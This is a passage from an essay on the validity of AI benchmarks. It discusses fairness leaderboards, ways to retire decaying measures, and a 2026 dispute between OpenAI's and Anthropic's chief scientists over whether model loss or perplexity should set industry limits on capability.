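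When Simson and colleagues prepared the same dataset in different ways, rankings by one fairness metric also changed much more than rankings by performance. Bias benchmarks often differ on which models are best. ImageNet's success is therefore limited evidence for fairness benchmarks. People can usually agree that a photograph shows a dog, so they can notice when an image benchmark is wrong.

### Whether a stable ranking helps if the name is wrong

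A ranking that holds up on new data shows that a benchmark measures something consistently, but doesn't show what it measures. BBQ accuracy, for example, tends to follow reasoning ability. If reasoning ability ranks models in much the same order across datasets, BBQ may also rank them consistently, and that consistency could make people more confident in the mistaken view that BBQ accuracy measures bias.

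Such a ranking can still be useful to someone who wants the thing it measures. A website that wants to remove rude comments could reasonably choose the classifier that best detects rudeness, even if the leaderboard is called "toxicity". But a hospital that wants a model without racial bias gains nothing from a ranking labeled "bias" that reliably measures reasoning ability. If the hospital skips its own tests, it may pick a worse model than it would have with no ranking. The benefits of shared data that Orr and Kang and Hardt describe do not depend on the name, because researchers could rename a benchmark after what it tests and still compare all their old results.

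As a different compromise, Wang and colleagues would keep fairness benchmarks but give up fairness leaderboards. Their example is software that captions photographs. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them follow a social scene, but some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing their gender. One benchmark could reward accurate guesses and another could reward captions that avoid guessing, but averaging the two scores would hide the conflict. Wang and colleagues would show the results side by side and let the people who deploy a system decide which matters more.

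They would allow a ranking for a single, well-understood use if its designers explain which values they put first, but would forbid unexplained rankings because people tend to favour the top entry whatever caveats come with it. The proposal agrees with the experiments on managers, who surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures. But it is untested, and a popular suite could become a default just as a single benchmark can.

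### What interrupts a loop

A rival measure starts at a disadvantage because researchers already use its predecessor. Folktables, which kept Adult's income threshold to make switching easy, was soon used almost as often as Adult but did not displace it. In the model, a rival that enters late with a single use is likely to stay rare unless enough researchers judge it on its merits.

People who suffer the consequences of a bad measure can also stop using it. Netflix had its own evidence of what customers did and lost nothing by ignoring the leaderboard once the prize was over, whereas an academic who ignores a leading benchmark may lose a publication. This suggests that hospitals, employers and others who use AI systems are better placed than researchers to abandon a poor measure, provided they collect their own evidence.

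Withdrawing a tool ends some loops at once. When Perspective closes, researchers will no longer be able to score new text with it, but if the field moved to Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's data, it would keep much of the old measure under a new name. A developer can also stop using a benchmark that remains available to others. Branford and Kraft cite OpenAI's explanation that it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, after analyses suggested that leading models had seen some of it in training. The test had been the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, so its later use could show whether other developers drop a benchmark after one large company does.

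A third approach is to set an expiry date for a measure in advance. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework. A benchmark would become invalid unless independent reviewers periodically confirmed that it still measured what it should. The essay lists warning signs, such as a sudden rush of near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and scores that improve while real-world results do not. It argues that every measure decays under enough pressure. ImageNet's long useful life suggests that the speed of decay varies widely, so a fixed expiry date could retire a good benchmark too early.

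A sunset clause helps only if someone examines new evidence before renewing the measure. Disregarding old papers would not by itself protect a neglected measure. Suppose researchers chose between two measures by copying only from the most recent hundred papers. Sooner or later, all hundred would use the same measure by chance, and after that nobody would pick the other.

### The dispute over perplexity

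In late 2026 two AI companies began to argue about a measure before the industry had adopted it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word fragments that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

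so better predictions mean a lower loss and a lower perplexity. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI models can do comes from this ability to predict, which they acquire in the first stage of training. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss had fallen to about 0.76. Those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

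Some outside observers welcomed the idea with reservations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. It also quotes someone at METR, an independent evaluation group, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than measuring computing power, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

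Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by earning rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability index is Anthropic's own.

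| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different index scores, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but not the highest index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, while their index rises from 130 to 140. The index is also a proxy, so the disagreement alone does not prove that loss is the flawed measure. A good independent explanation is that o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and loss cannot measure the effects of that training.

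Kaplan's second objection is that developers could shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Developers usually game benchmarks to make a model look stronger, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look weaker. The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This is a prediction about how companies would behave, and it would be weaker if the limits also covered other measures.

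The proposal also lacks the main advantage of a shared benchmark, which is that results can be compared directly. OpenAI measures its loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses different private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company does not mean the same as 0.8 at the other. Outsiders can compare only how fast each company's figure falls. Publishing a common test would make the losses comparable, but companies could then train on it. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan suggests getting around this by placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

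Both sides want shared measures, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give this one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Pachocki's plan also allows other evidence, since Kaplan describes it as limits based on "loss and other measurements". If a later agreement keeps the loss figure and drops the other measurements, the written objections from 2026 will make the omission easy to spot.
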